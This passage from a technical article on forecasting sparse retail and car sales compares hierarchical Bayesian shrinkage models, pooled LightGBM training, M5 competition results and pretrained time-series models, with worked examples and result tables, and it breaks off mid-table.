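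Sale sizes are usually uneven, with many small orders and a few very large ones, so TSB-HB uses their logarithms. The weight on the item's own average log size is n₊/(n₊ + σ²/τ²), where n₊ is the number of days with a sale, σ² is the variance of log sizes within an item, and τ² is the variance between items. Suppose the item sold nine units on each of two days, a typical sale in the panel is four units, and σ²/τ² is 2. The weight is then 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, which gives a typical size of 6 units, halfway between 4 and 9 on a log scale. Because large orders pull the average above the typical value, the expected size is 6 × e^(σ²/2), or 7.7 units if σ² is 0.5. With a 0.12 probability of a sale each day, the forecast is 0.12 × 7.7 = 0.92 units a day, although the item has sold only 0.6 a day so far.

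An item with no history gets the panel's values. With n = 0, the formula gives a 4/20 = 0.2 chance of a sale each day, and the typical sale is four units. Under the group distribution, 95% of new items should have a daily chance between about 0.06 and 0.40. If the new item sells on three of its first five days, its estimated chance rises to 7/25 = 0.28.

The expected size of a new item's sales needs an extra correction because the item's average is uncertain. The model uses the logarithm of size, so this uncertainty raises the mean. In the example, the correction raises the expected size from 5.1 to 5.8 units. Bai and Chu's point forecast omits it, so under the model's assumptions the forecast would be about 12% too low for a new item.

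### Results on retail data

Bai and Chu tested TSB-HB on daily sales of 3,649 items from an online retailer, over 97% of them intermittent or lumpy, and on 5,000 intermittent series from the Walmart data of the M5 competition. They fitted each model on the early part of every series and forecast the whole remaining period without updating the model. On the online-retail data, they also ran TSB-HB without shrinkage.

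| Method | Online retail: mean absolute error | Online retail: root mean squared error | Walmart: mean absolute error | Walmart: root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSB | 5.57 | 18.73 | 1.23 | 2.99 |
| TSB-HB | 5.66 | 17.78 | 1.16 | 2.68 |
| TSB-HB without shrinkage | 5.99 | 17.76 | – | – |

Plain TSB had the lower absolute error on the online-retail data, but this is probably weak evidence of its quality. With its standard settings, TSB gives the latest day 45% of the weight when it updates the chance of a sale. Ten days without a sale reduce the estimate by a factor of about 400, so TSB forecasts almost nothing for an item that hasn't sold recently. Forecasts near zero get a low absolute error on data with so many zeros. In the paper's second version, forecasting zero for every item on every day gave an error of 4.75, lower than that of any real method.

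The comparison with TSB also mixes the effect of shrinkage with that of a longer memory, but the last row of the table separates them. Shrinkage reduced the absolute error by 5.6% and slightly increased the squared error, although Bai and Chu write that removing it made every measure worse. Shrinkage also seems to have lowered the forecasts, which were on average 0.80 units a day too low with it and 0.11 too low without it. Lower forecasts alone tend to reduce absolute error on such data. The RMSSE figures cannot show whether shrinkage improved accuracy, because the paper gives TSB-HB's score as 4.79 in one place and 1.18 in another.

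On the Walmart series, TSB-HB beat TSB by 6.1% on absolute error and 10.5% on root mean squared error. It also beat the bias-corrected version of Croston's method by 3% and 5%. On 100 of the online-retail items, it had a 16% lower absolute error than a neural network trained on all of them, with a nearly equal RMSSE. Its 80% prediction intervals for online retail contained 90% of actual sales and were about a third as wide as those of an automatic ARIMA model (a standard method for regular series). However, ARIMA intervals assume symmetric errors, which makes them easy to outperform on data that are mostly zeros.

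The paper's second version tests the sharing itself more cleanly. Bai and Chu replaced TSB-HB with a successor, EBB, and added three monthly datasets on slow-moving items. They then turned off shrinkage and left everything else the same, both with the full histories and with much shorter ones. The table gives the resulting change in pinball loss, an error measure for forecast quantiles. A positive number means the forecasts got worse without shrinkage.

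| Data | Full history | Change without shrinkage | Shortest history | Change without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retail | 119 days | 0.0% | 14 days | 0.0% |
| Walmart | 1,294 days | −0.6% | 28 days | −1.4% |
| Automotive items | 18 months | +1.2% | 6 months | +5.2% |
| Car parts | 45 months | −2.2% | 6 months | +2.3% |
| Royal Air Force parts | 72 months | +0.7% | 6 months | +11.8% |

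Shrinkage helped on all three monthly data sets when the history was six months, and almost all of the gain came from better estimates of the chance of a sale. It made no difference to the online-retail forecasts, even with two weeks of data. Online-retail items differ so much in how often they sell that, in the item weights, the panel average counts only as much as about two days of an item's own history. For the Royal Air Force parts, nearly all of which sell rarely, the group average counts as much as several hundred months. For shrinkage to be useful, the series must therefore be alike as well as short. The results can also be unstable. With twelve months of Royal Air Force data, the forecasts were 2.8% better without shrinkage, which Bai and Chu attribute to having to form groups from only twelve observations.

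### When demand changes

TSB-HB assumes that an item's chance of a sale never changes. Bai and Chu show an item that sold on 43% of days in one 90-day period and 13% in the next. A model with fixed parameters averages the two and forecasts about 28%, roughly twice the recent rate.

EBB deals with this by giving less weight to older sales. It multiplies each past day's weight by a factor w for every day since, so at w = 0.98 a sale a month ago counts for about half as much as one today. For the item above, this would give an estimate of about 18%. EBB applies the same factor when it estimates the group distribution, so the average it shrinks towards also follows recent sales.

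With forgetting, the total weight of an item's history cannot exceed 1/(1 − w) days, which is 20 days at w = 0.95. In the example with a prior strength of 20, the weight on the item's own data would never exceed one half, even after ten years on sale. The group average therefore always influences the forecast, so a badly chosen group makes the forecast permanently worse.

Bai and Chu chose w by testing eight values on the last fifth of the training data, and some forgetting worked best on all five data sets. The chosen values ranged from 0.90 for car parts to 0.997 for the Royal Air Force parts. On the online-retail data, forgetting lowered the absolute error from 5.76 to 5.53, slightly below plain TSB's, but raised the root mean squared error by about 1%.

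### Segment, region and cluster effects

A single panel average is a poor target for a company whose products range from city cars to vans. The forecaster can replace it with a sum of effects. For the average monthly sales μ of one series, the model becomes

log μ = a + segment effect + region effect + cluster effect + series effect,

where a is the overall level and a cluster is a group of series with similar sales behaviour. For the chance of a sale p, the same sum describes the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps p between 0 and 1. Each kind of effect has its own normal distribution around zero, with a spread that the forecaster estimates from the data. If regions hardly differ, the estimated spread between them is small and the region effects shrink towards zero, so the forecaster need not decide beforehand whether region matters.

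When groups are nested, shrinkage pulls each group's estimate towards the estimate for the group above it. Suppose estate cars average four sales a month, and one estate model line has three variants, each on sale for four months, with average sales of two a month per variant. Suppose also that monthly sales have a variance of 4 within a series, and that true averages have a variance of 1 between variants of a line and 1 between lines. The error in the line's observed average then has a variance of (1 + 4/4)/3 = 0.67. The line's weight is 1/(1 + 0.67) = 0.6, and its estimate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. A fourth variant with no sales history starts at 2.8 cars a month. If the line had only one variant with the same average, its weight would be a third, and a new variant would start at 3.3.

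Crossed effects let a forecast draw on two groupings at once, such as segment and country. Suppose a typical series sells four cars a month, estates sell 20% less, and series in Portugal sell 50% less. A new estate variant in Portugal then starts with a forecast of 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 cars a month. This calculation assumes that estates sell 20% less in every country. Adding an effect for each combination of segment and country relaxes this assumption, and the model shrinks that effect towards zero where there are few series to support it. If two groupings coincide, for example because the company sells convertibles only in Spain, the data show only the sum of the two effects. The model then divides the sum in proportion to the variances of the effects, so the split gives no basis for forecasting convertible sales in Italy.

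Good group effects also reduce the weight on a series' own data. In the earlier example, better grouping moved break-even from four months to 16, which lowered the weight after four months from a half to a fifth. The forecast then relies more on the group, which now predicts the series better.

Agosta and Inchiosa (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for Multi-Location Sales Transaction Forecasting*, fitted crossed effects for store and day of the week to sales from 49 fast-food outlets. They summarised each day at each store by three numbers (the level of sales, the trend during the day and the peakedness) and modelled each as an overall mean plus a store effect plus a weekday effect. For the store predictions, the model's error was between 1% and 4% lower than that of plain averages. For the weekday predictions, it was higher for the level of sales and 2% and 9% lower for the other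 two numbers. The weight formula implies small gains here because each store had dozens of days of data. Because demand had shifted over the year, they split the days at random, so the test did not measure how well the model forecasts future sales.

A spread is hard to estimate from a few groups. If the effects of four regions have a standard deviation of 10%, a 95% confidence interval for the true spread between regions runs from 6% to 37%. With fifty regions it runs from 8% to 12%. The estimate can also collapse to zero. Bai and Chu approximate the probability of this for a pool of k items as

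Φ(−ρ√((k − 1)/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the share of the variance between the items' averages that reflects real differences. With two months of data, a within-series variance of 16 and a between-series variance of 4, ρ is 4/(4 + 8) = 1/3. The probability of a collapse is 32% with five items and 5% with fifty. When it happens, every item gets exactly the group average, whatever its own sales.

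A fully Bayesian model lets the forecaster set a plausible range for the spread beforehand, which prevents the collapse. The problem matters mainly when the groups are both few and small. If each of four regions has thousands of sales, their estimated effects have little noise, and almost any spread gives them a weight close to 1.

### Unusual items

Stein's result concerns the total error over all the series, so shrinkage can still make individual estimates worse. Items far from the rest of their group are most at risk. With a panel average of 0.2 and a prior strength of 20, an item that sells on one day in 364 would get an estimate of 5/384 = 0.013, which is still almost five times its observed rate after a full year.

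*Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling of Sparse Count Processes in Retail Analytics* (Pitkin, Manolopoulou and Ross, 2018) models the daily sales of 17 tablet computers, each totalled across five supermarkets in south London. One tablet accounted for three quarters of all sales, and none of the others sold more than 36 units in the training year. One part of the model predicts whether a tablet sells on a given day, and another predicts how many units it sells if it does. The chance of a sale depends on price, weekday, month and Christmas. The model also raises this chance for a while after a sale of the same tablet or another from the same brand, because sales came in bursts. In the hierarchical version, each tablet's coefficients come from a distribution around a shared average.

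The models were trained on 364 days and scored on the next 100. The score is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, so closer to zero is better. Sharing improved the total score from −213.4 to −207.7 for whether a tablet would sell, and from −51.3 to −46.3 for the number sold. The versions without sharing fitted the training year better and the test period worse, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

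Sharing improved the total score for the chance of a sale, but about 90% of the net gain came from the best seller. Nine tablets' scores improved and eight got worse. The best seller had by far the most data, so it probably gained more from tighter limits on its month and weekday effects than from the sales of the other tablets. The slowest seller's score worsened most in relative terms. It sold one unit in the training year and none in the test period, and its scores imply an average forecast chance of a sale of about 2% a day with sharing and 0.3% without.

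Pitkin and colleagues set the spread of the group distribution to a small value by hand instead of estimating it. On the log-odds scale, the spread for a tablet's basic chance of a sale was at most 0.22, while the observed rates of the fastest and slowest sellers were about six units apart. With a larger spread, the slowest tablet's estimate would have been pulled less towards the group average. A group distribution with heavier tails than the normal also helps, because it allows for a few extreme items without weakening the shrinkage of the rest. Separate group averages for fast and slow sellers help too.

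Sharing did help where a tablet's history lacked a seasonal event. One tablet sold only one unit in the training year, and not at Christmas. With sharing, the model's 95% interval included the tablet's sale the following Christmas season, because other tablets had sold well the Christmas before.

### Sharing a seasonal pattern

Sharing data across series should help most with seasonality, because few series have enough data to estimate their own. Chapados (2014), in *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, tested this on weekly sales of a bug spray in 24 stores of an American retailer. He gave the model the full history of four stores and only the last four weeks before the forecast period for the other twenty. Each store had its own level, seasonal effects and response to other known influences, and the stores' coefficients came from a shared distribution.

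For the twenty stores with four observations, sharing reduced the relative squared error by 46%, from 7.69 with a separate model for each store to 4.13, and the absolute error by 18%. The separate models could do little more than forecast a constant, while the shared model applied the seasonal pattern of the four stores with complete data to the others. This case favours sharing because all the stores sold the same strongly seasonal product. Chapados also tested the model on two larger data sets, of glue sticks and spare parts, but without sharing between the series.

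His model lets each store's demand level drift from week to week and return gradually to a long-run average. This suits a temporary disturbance better than a product in permanent decline. The model also allows for extra zeros from causes such as empty shelves, which would otherwise lower the estimate of demand.

Computing time limits which of these models a retailer can use. Chapados points out that a chain with 100,000 items and 1,000 stores needs forecasts for 100 million series. For a single series, a normal approximation to the full Bayesian model took a few seconds and forecast about as well as simulation, which took about 30 times as long. TSB-HB and EBB are much faster because the beta distribution gives a formula for the estimate, so they need no simulation. EBB took at most four minutes to search for the best settings and about two minutes to forecast the 5,000 Walmart series on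 one workstation. Models with crossed effects for segment and region generally have no such formula, so they need simulation or an approximation.

Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, fit a separate model to each item and link the models through a shared pattern, instead of fitting a joint model. In their supermarket application, this is the weekly sales pattern. They estimate it from the total sales of all spaghetti in one store, where it stands out clearly from the noise, and pass many simulated versions of it to the models for the individual spaghetti items, so the item forecasts reflect the uncertainty in it. Each item has its own level, its own response to price and a coefficient for how strongly it follows the shared pattern, all of which can change over time. In each part of an item's model, this one coefficient replaces six weekday coefficients.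 Because the item models run independently, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of items.

Information flows only from the total to the items, and the best sellers dominate the shared pattern. The model can vary how strongly an item follows that pattern, but it cannot move the item's peak to another day, even if the item sells in a different pattern.

Berry and West compared this model with separate models for four of the store's 17 spaghetti items, forecasting up to 14 days ahead over 100 days. The items ranged from 9.5 sales a day to one sale every ten days. The shared pattern lowered the scaled squared error by an average of 6%, 6%, 3% and 4% for the four items. The absolute error for the slowest item did not change because both models forecast a median of zero every day. For each item and horizon, Berry and West reported the best of several model settings on the test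 period, so both models' errors look somewhat smaller than they would in practice. They expect new products to gain most from the shared pattern, but the comparison did not test this because all four items had the same length of history.

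## Training one machine-learning model per pool

Grouped training, the other form of partial pooling, fits one shared model to each pool of series, usually a machine-learning model.

### One table for many series

Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, describes the usual approach as turning forecasting into a regression problem. The forecaster builds a table with one row for each series in each month. One column holds the sales to predict, and the others hold features, which are facts known before that month began.

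| Series | Month | Sales last month | Average of last three months | Country | Body type | Sales to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate, Portugal | November | 3 | 3.67 | Portugal | Estate | 4 |
| Estate, Portugal | December | 4 | 4.33 | Portugal | Estate | 3 |
| Hatchback, Spain | December | 33 | 32 | Spain | Hatchback | 40 |

If some features reach back a year, a 24-month series has only twelve usable rows for training its own model. A model shared across 1,000 such series gets 12,000 rows. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) uses features typical of retail work: past sales at several lags, rolling averages, the calendar, special events, and labels for the store, product and category.

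Most retail forecasters fit such tables with gradient-boosted trees, often using the open-source program LightGBM. A decision tree sorts the rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the series sold more than two units last month or whether the month is December, and gives the same prediction to all rows in the same final group. The program builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors left by those before it. A Portuguese estate and a Norwegian van with similar recent sales may therefore share a prediction. The series in a pool share the relationship between the features and the next month's sales.

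High-volume series can dominate this relationship. If the model forecasts 20% too little for a hatchback that sells 30 a month and for an estate that sells three, the squared errors are 36 and 0.36, so the hatchback's row counts 100 times as much. Dividing each series by its own past average, which Bojer calls mean scaling, makes the two rows count equally. It also lets the model apply a pattern such as "20% more in December" to series of any size. But equal weights give too much influence to slow sellers, whose sales are mostly noise relative to their average.

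Poisson loss, an error measure based on the Poisson distribution, is a compromise that gives the hatchback's row ten times the weight of the estate's. Many retail forecasters use the related Tweedie loss, which suits data with many zeros and a few large sales. Its power can be set between 1 and 2, and the hatchback's row gets about eight times the estate's weight at 1.1 and about three times at 1.5. With either loss, LightGBM's trees multiply the forecast instead of adding to it, so a single December branch can raise both forecasts by the same percentage even without scaling.

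### How this differs from shrinkage

This procedure can pull forecasts towards a group average even though it has no explicit step for doing so. Suppose every series has four months of history and the model is a straight line with one input, the series' own average. With the earlier within-series variance of 16 and between-series variance of 4, the best line through all the rows has a slope of 4/(4 + 16/4) = 0.5. Its forecasts lie halfway between each series' own average and the overall average, which matches the shrinkage formula without requiring an estimate of either variance.

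The match no longer holds when histories differ in length. A series with twelve months of data should get a slope of 0.75, but the line has one slope for all series. Tree models can adjust for this if the table includes months on sale as a feature. A shrinkage model makes the adjustment automatically.

A shrinkage model can also give convertibles their own seasonal pattern, partly pulled towards the group's. A shared model gives every series the same pattern unless a feature distinguishes convertibles from other cars. Sales in the same month last year could serve as that feature for a fast seller, but for a car that sells three a month they are mostly noise, and body type works much better.

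These machine-learning models also usually forecast average sales, not the chance of a sale. Damato and colleagues found that gradient-boosted trees gave good average forecasts for series with many zeros, but that versions forecasting the whole range of outcomes were less effective. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, tested LightGBM on nine public data sets from four retailers and used its past errors to turn its forecasts into probabilities. The average squared error for the chance that an item would sell nothing was 0.190, compared with 0.138 from simply using each series' share of periods without sales over the previous year. A planner who needs that probability is therefore better off modelling it directly, as the shrinkage models for sparse sales do.

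### Direct and recursive forecasts

A model trained on a table like the one above forecasts one month ahead, but planners usually need forecasts for several months. A recursive forecast applies the same model repeatedly, treating each forecast as if it were actual sales. In the first section, a shared function forecast sales of 33 for a hatchback by adding 0.3 times last month's sales to 0.7 times the twelve-month average. For the following month, the 33 replaces last month's sales. If the month that drops out of the average had 30 sales, the average rises from 30 to 30.25, and the new forecast is 0.3 × 33 + 0.7 × 30.25 = 31.1.

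A direct forecast uses only actual sales. The forecaster can train a separate model for each step ahead, or train one model with the number of steps as an extra feature, as Damato and colleagues did with LightGBM. The second method repeats every row once for each step, so with a 28-day horizon the daily Walmart data from the M5 competition would grow from about 58 million rows to 1.6 billion. Using only sales at least 28 days old for every step takes less computation, but then the forecast for tomorrow leaves out the last four weeks.

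Recursive forecasts always use the latest data, but their errors can accumulate. In sparse series, a slow item's daily sales are whole numbers, mostly zeros, while the recursion feeds in averages such as 0.4, which never occurs in the training data. Features such as the number of days since the last sale also no longer have a clear meaning.

Iyer and Dabbeeru compared the two approaches over 52 weeks on seven of their data sets, using LightGBM. One version forecast 13 weeks at a time and used each block as input for the next, and the other forecast the whole year directly. The direct version had the lower error on four data sets. On the Walmart data its error was 0.839, against 0.931 for the block-by-block version, but on most of the other data sets the difference was small.

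### A group label as a feature or as a dividing line

A forecaster can account for country by adding it as a column in the table or by training a separate model for each country. With the column, a tree can split the rows by country wherever that reduces the error and leave them together elsewhere. If every tree began with a split by country, the single model would amount to a set of separate ones. One model with a country column can therefore do nearly everything that separate models do, and it can still estimate the effect of December from all countries at once. A separate model for Portugal, with 40 series of twelve rows each, would have only 480 rows to learn from, and its 40 observations of December would all come from the same December.

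Separate models make sense when the relationships between inputs and sales differ broadly between pools. In a single model of limited size, large countries supply most of the rows and so determine most of the splits, and a small country with unusual buying habits may never get a split of its own. Separate models can also have their own settings and loss functions, and the forecaster can retrain each one independently. However, small pools make data problems worse. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025) reports that LightGBM models for individual product groups became severely biased after the researchers filled gaps in the training data. Working with the whole category kept bias much closer to its original level.

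The label can also identify the individual item, which lets the model fit a level for each one. This moves the model some way back towards no pooling. Iyer and Dabbeeru tested how much this hurts forecasts when the product range changes. They kept a fifth of the items out of training, then forecast those items from their recent sales, with and without an item label in the model. For comparison, they forecast the same items with models that had trained on them.

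The table gives their results as WRMSSE, where lower is better. WRMSSE averages the RMSSE of all series at each level of the sales hierarchy, weighted by share of sales, and then averages over the levels. Favorita is a grocery chain in Ecuador, Breakfast at the Frat is a data set of breakfast foods, and Dominick's was a supermarket chain in Chicago.

| Data | Trained on the items: with label | Without label | Items kept out: with label | Without label |
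|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (M5) | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.918 | 0.851 |
| Favorita | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.843 | 0.603 |
| Dominick's cheese | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| Dominick's snack crackers | 0.591 | 0.650 | 0.753 | 0.663 |

The item label slightly to moderately improved forecasts for familiar items on all five data sets. On four of the five, it made forecasts for unfamiliar items much worse, and the total forecast for those items fell to between 66% and 93% of actual sales. A tree that splits by item sends a new label down a default branch, whether or not that branch suits it. Segment and country labels reduce this risk because a new car variant normally belongs to a segment and a country already in the data. The test used existing items with recent sales, so it does not cover a launch with no history.

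### The M5 competition

The best-known demonstration of grouped training is the M5 competition, which Kaggle hosted from March to June 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams took part, forecasting 28 days of sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. The organisers added up these forecasts to score all 42,840 series in the hierarchy, using the WRMSSE over twelve levels, from the company total to single products in single stores. Each level had the same weight, so the one series of total sales counted as much as all 30,490 series at the bottom together.

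YeonJun In, then an undergraduate in South Korea, won with a method that In and Jung (2022) later described in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling*. In trained LightGBM models on pools at three levels:

- 10 pools, one for each store
- 30 pools, one for each product category in each store
- 70 pools, one for each department in each store

Each pool had a recursive and a direct model, for a total of 220 models. The forecast for a product in a store was the plain average of the six models whose pools included it. In tests on earlier months, the recursive models had been more accurate on average but less stable, so In combined them with the direct ones. All the models used the Tweedie loss, with features for prices, promotions, special events and past sales.

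The winning score was 0.520, 22.4% better than the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks. That benchmark fitted exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method, to each product in each store separately and added up the forecasts. The gain was concentrated near the top of the hierarchy.

| Level | Series | Best benchmark | Winner | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
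| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Department in a store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product in a store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| All twelve levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

The gain at the bottom level was small partly because most of the error there is chance variation. The scoring also rewarded accuracy on high-revenue products. A comparison of the 50 best entries by average rank, which counts every series equally, placed the winner 13th.

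The 22.4% combines the effect of pooling with the effects of a different algorithm and more information about prices and events. Two pairs of benchmarks isolate the effect of pooling better. The organisers trained a small neural network both separately on each series and once on all series together, and did the same with a random forest (an average of many independent decision trees). Pooling lowered the bottom-level error by 2.4% for the network and 0.9% for the forest. Over all twelve levels, the shared network scored 0.961 and the shared forest 1.065, both far worse than exponential smoothing at 0.671. These models used little more than the last 14 days of sales, so they could not recognise holidays or price changes. Only 7.5% of the teams beat the best benchmark, although shared LightGBM models were very popular among competitors.

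The four LightGBM entries among the top five all used models trained separately by store or department. Nahrendorf and colleagues later extended the winning method to a car maker's sales.

### Did the M5 pools help?

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested the winner's six kinds of model on five successive 28-day periods, the last of which was the competition's test period. They also trained one recursive and one direct model on all 30,490 series, using the winner's features. The table gives the average error over the five periods.

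| Pools | Product in a store: recursive | Direct | Company total: recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all series | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.459 | 0.420 |
| 10, by store | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.468 | 0.525 |
| 30, by store and category | 0.841 | 0.859 | 0.390 | 0.582 |
| 70, by store and department | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.358 | 0.661 |

For single products in single stores, larger pools were consistently better, but only by about 1%. Recursive models beat direct ones in every period. The average of the winner's six models scored 0.841, so a single recursive model for all series would have been slightly more accurate at this level and much simpler to run. Pooling the series mattered more than the size of the pools, as separate regressions for each series, with price and calendar as inputs, had an average error of 0.928.

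For the company total, smaller pools helped the recursive models and hurt the direct ones. The results also changed greatly from one period to the next. The recursive model for all series scored 0.213 in one period and 0.537 in the next, while the direct model went from 0.565 to 0.188. Ma and Fildes trace this instability to errors that many products share. If 30,490 forecasts have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the error of their total is 17 times as large as it would be with independent errors. Training minimises the errors of the individual series without accounting for the correlation between them. Dividing the data into pools only sometimes reduces this correlation.

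Averaging the six models made the total less erratic but did not remove the problem. Ma and Fildes also trained one model on the 70 department totals and split its forecasts among the products by their recent shares of sales. This method had a lower average error over the twelve levels than the winner's method in four of the five periods, although it was less accurate for single products in three of them. The winner's method did better in the competition period. Ma and Fildes conclude that the final ranking was partly due to chance.

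M5 competitors used separate pools partly because Kaggle's free computers had limited memory. Maintaining 220 models for years would be a heavy burden for a company. In tests on the M5 data and another retail data set, Zanotti found that averaging two or three different shared models often came close to the best accuracy. Retraining them less often also saved a lot of computing time and made average forecasts only slightly less accurate.

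### Models pretrained on other companies' data

Full pooling can extend beyond a company's own data. A pretrained time-series model, also called a foundation model, is a large neural network that its developer has trained on a huge collection of series from many fields. The user gives it the history of one series and gets a forecast without further training. Examples are Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Mistral's Timestral, which was released in October 2026.

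Iyer and Dabbeeru first tried a smaller step in this direction by training LightGBM on each of their data sets together with others, such as Walmart's sales with Favorita's. The additional data made forecasts for single items in single stores worse on all nine data sets. On the Walmart data, the error at that level rose from 0.858 to 0.876. The extra series were probably too different to help much.

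They then compared LightGBM, trained on the retailer's own series, with pretrained models used as published. The forecasts ran 28 days ahead on daily data and eight weeks ahead on weekly data, over four to six test periods that were not used to choose the settings. The table gives the WRMSSE over all levels for four of the nine data sets, starting with the one that has the most zeros. The last column is for a forecast that repeats the sales from one season earlier.

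| Data | Periods with no sales | LightGBM | TimesFM | TimesFM with prices and promotions | Chronos-Bolt | Timestral | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (M5) | 56% | 0.697 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 1.184 | 0.988 | 1.146 |
| Dominick's painkillers | 52% | 0.702 | 0.804 | 0.723 | 0.846 | 1.341 | 1.374 |
| Favorita | 20% | 0.448 | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.662 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 8% | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.482 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 1.038 |

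LightGBM beat all three pretrained models on all nine data sets when the pretrained models were given only past sales. Part of its lead came from using planned prices and promotions. Given the same information, TimesFM came close to LightGBM on painkillers and beat it on breakfast foods, which have few zeros. The information did not help TimesFM on the Walmart data, where LightGBM's error remained 28% lower than that of the best pretrained model. The gap on those data was wider for forecasts a year ahead, with an error of 0.839 for LightGBM and 1.708 for TimesFM.

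The comparison favours LightGBM in one respect, because Iyer and Dabbeeru tuned its settings for each data set and left the pretrained models as they were. It may also favour the pretrained models, because the Walmart data have been public since 2020 and a developer could have included them in their training data.

Sparse series also make it easy to misjudge a pretrained model, because forecasts near zero score well on absolute error. Iyer and Dabbeeru used TimesFM's mean forecast because its median fell well below total Walmart sales. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports a test of the newer TimesFM-3 on simulated series with many zeros. Its absolute error looked good, but its forecasts were too low by nearly as much as a forecast of zero for every period, which would leave a shop persistently out of stock. A statistical model designed for such series forecast the range of possible sales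 better at every length of history. However, the simulated sales were independent from one period to the next, so a series' own past distribution was close to the best possible forecast. Real sales have seasons and trends that a pretrained model might pick up.

A company can also fine-tune a pretrained model by continuing its training on the company's own series. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on the Walmart data had higher errors at the three lowest levels of the hierarchy, and proposes combining several models to reduce them. Higher errors at the lowest levels are not specific to pretrained models, since the M5 winner's error also rose from 0.199 for the company total to 0.884 for single products in single stores.

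Pretrained models may be more useful alongside a company's own model than in place of it. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's results for single items in single stores, the plain average of LightGBM and TimesFM with prices and promotions had a lower error than LightGBM alone on eight of the nine data sets. On the Walmart data, the error fell by 2%, from 0.858 to 0.839. On the ninth data set, frozen meals, it rose by 5%.

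## Grouping by product segment and by region

Most companies already record a segment and a country for every series, so a forecaster can pool by these labels without running a clustering algorithm. Whether this improves the forecasts depends on which parts of the sales pattern series with the same label share.

### What segments and regions share

Products in the same segment have similar uses and prices, and often similar life cycles. Buyers in most countries want convertibles for the summer, and many cars sell less as newer rivals in their segment come out. Sales series from the same country are affected by the same economy, tax rules and public holidays, and by many of the same promotions. In Britain, sales of nearly all cars jump in March and September, when new number plates come out.

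| Part of the model | Within a segment | Within a country or region |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Weak link, since a best-seller and a niche model can have the same body type | Weak link, since products in one market differ greatly in popularity |
| Seasonality | Strong where it comes from how people use the product | Strong where it comes from climate or the tax year |
| Growth and decline | Similar at the same product age | Similar on the same date, through the economy |
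| Price response | Similar if products have the same kind of buyers and rivals | Similar if incomes and competitors are alike |
| Holiday effects | Size may be similar, but dates vary by country | Same dates, and often a similar size |

Neither segment nor region predicts a series' level well, but the level is also the component best estimated from the series' own data. In the earlier example, with two years of sales, the estate car's own data had a weight of 87% for its level and 6% for its seasonal pattern.

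Two estate cars launched three years apart may follow the same curve of growth and decline, but a model given only calendar dates cannot align their curves. Pooling by segment therefore requires months since launch as an input, while pooling by country requires the local calendar to account for holidays.

For promotions, the retail chain can matter more than the area. Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Lin (2019), in *Prices and Promotions in U.S. Retail Markets*, examined weekly prices of nearly 50,000 products in 17,184 American stores from 81 chains. For the median product, the local area explains 47% of the national variance in price, the chain 70%, and the two together 88%. Individual promotions also tend to coincide in a chain's stores within one market. A manufacturer that sells through several chains should probably group its series by chain and area, not by area alone, when it estimates promotion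 effects.

### Comparing variances within and between groups

A forecaster can check these expectations by calculating each part of the pattern for every combination of segment and country. The invented figures below cover two parts, the summer share and the December index. The summer share is the percentage of a year's sales made from April to September. The December index is December sales as a percentage of an average month's sales.

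| Segment | Summer share: Portugal | Spain | Norway | December index: Portugal | Spain | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate | 51 | 51 | 54 | 96 | 108 | 144 |
| City car | 50 | 53 | 56 | 92 | 104 | 146 |
| Convertible | 67 | 70 | 70 | 82 | 88 | 130 |

The three summer shares in each segment have a variance of 3 for estates, 9 for city cars and 3 for convertibles, so the average variance within a segment is 5. The segment averages are 52, 53 and 69, which have a variance of 91. The same calculation by country, and for the December index, gives the other figures.

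| Variance | Summer share | December index |
|---|---|---|
| Within segments | 5 | 704 |
| Between segment averages | 91 | 76 |
| Within countries | 92 | 80 |
| Between country averages | 4 | 700 |

A grouping label is useful when series vary little within each group and a lot between groups. Here segment is the right label for the summer pattern and country is the right one for December, perhaps because Norwegian buyers are avoiding a tax rise in January. A forecaster who used only one label for the whole model would get one of the two patterns badly wrong.

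These variances include chance variation. If each combination represents 10,000 sales, chance adds about 0.2 to the variance of the summer share and 13 to that of the December index. With 1,000 sales, it adds about 2.4 and 130. The 130 is larger than the whole variance observed within countries, so the forecaster could not tell whether segments in the same country really differ in December. Single variants that sell 36 cars a year are far too noisy for this check, so the forecaster should use totals or subtract the noise as described earlier.

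### Crossed pools and overlapping groupings

Pooling by both segment and region, as the example seems to require, multiplies the number of pools, because each combination, such as estates in Norway, needs its own. Suppose a car maker has 3,000 series in eight segments and 30 countries, with twelve usable months each. Crossing the two labels would give up to 240 pools.

| Pools | Number | Series per pool | Rows per pool |
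|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 8 | 375 | 4,500 |
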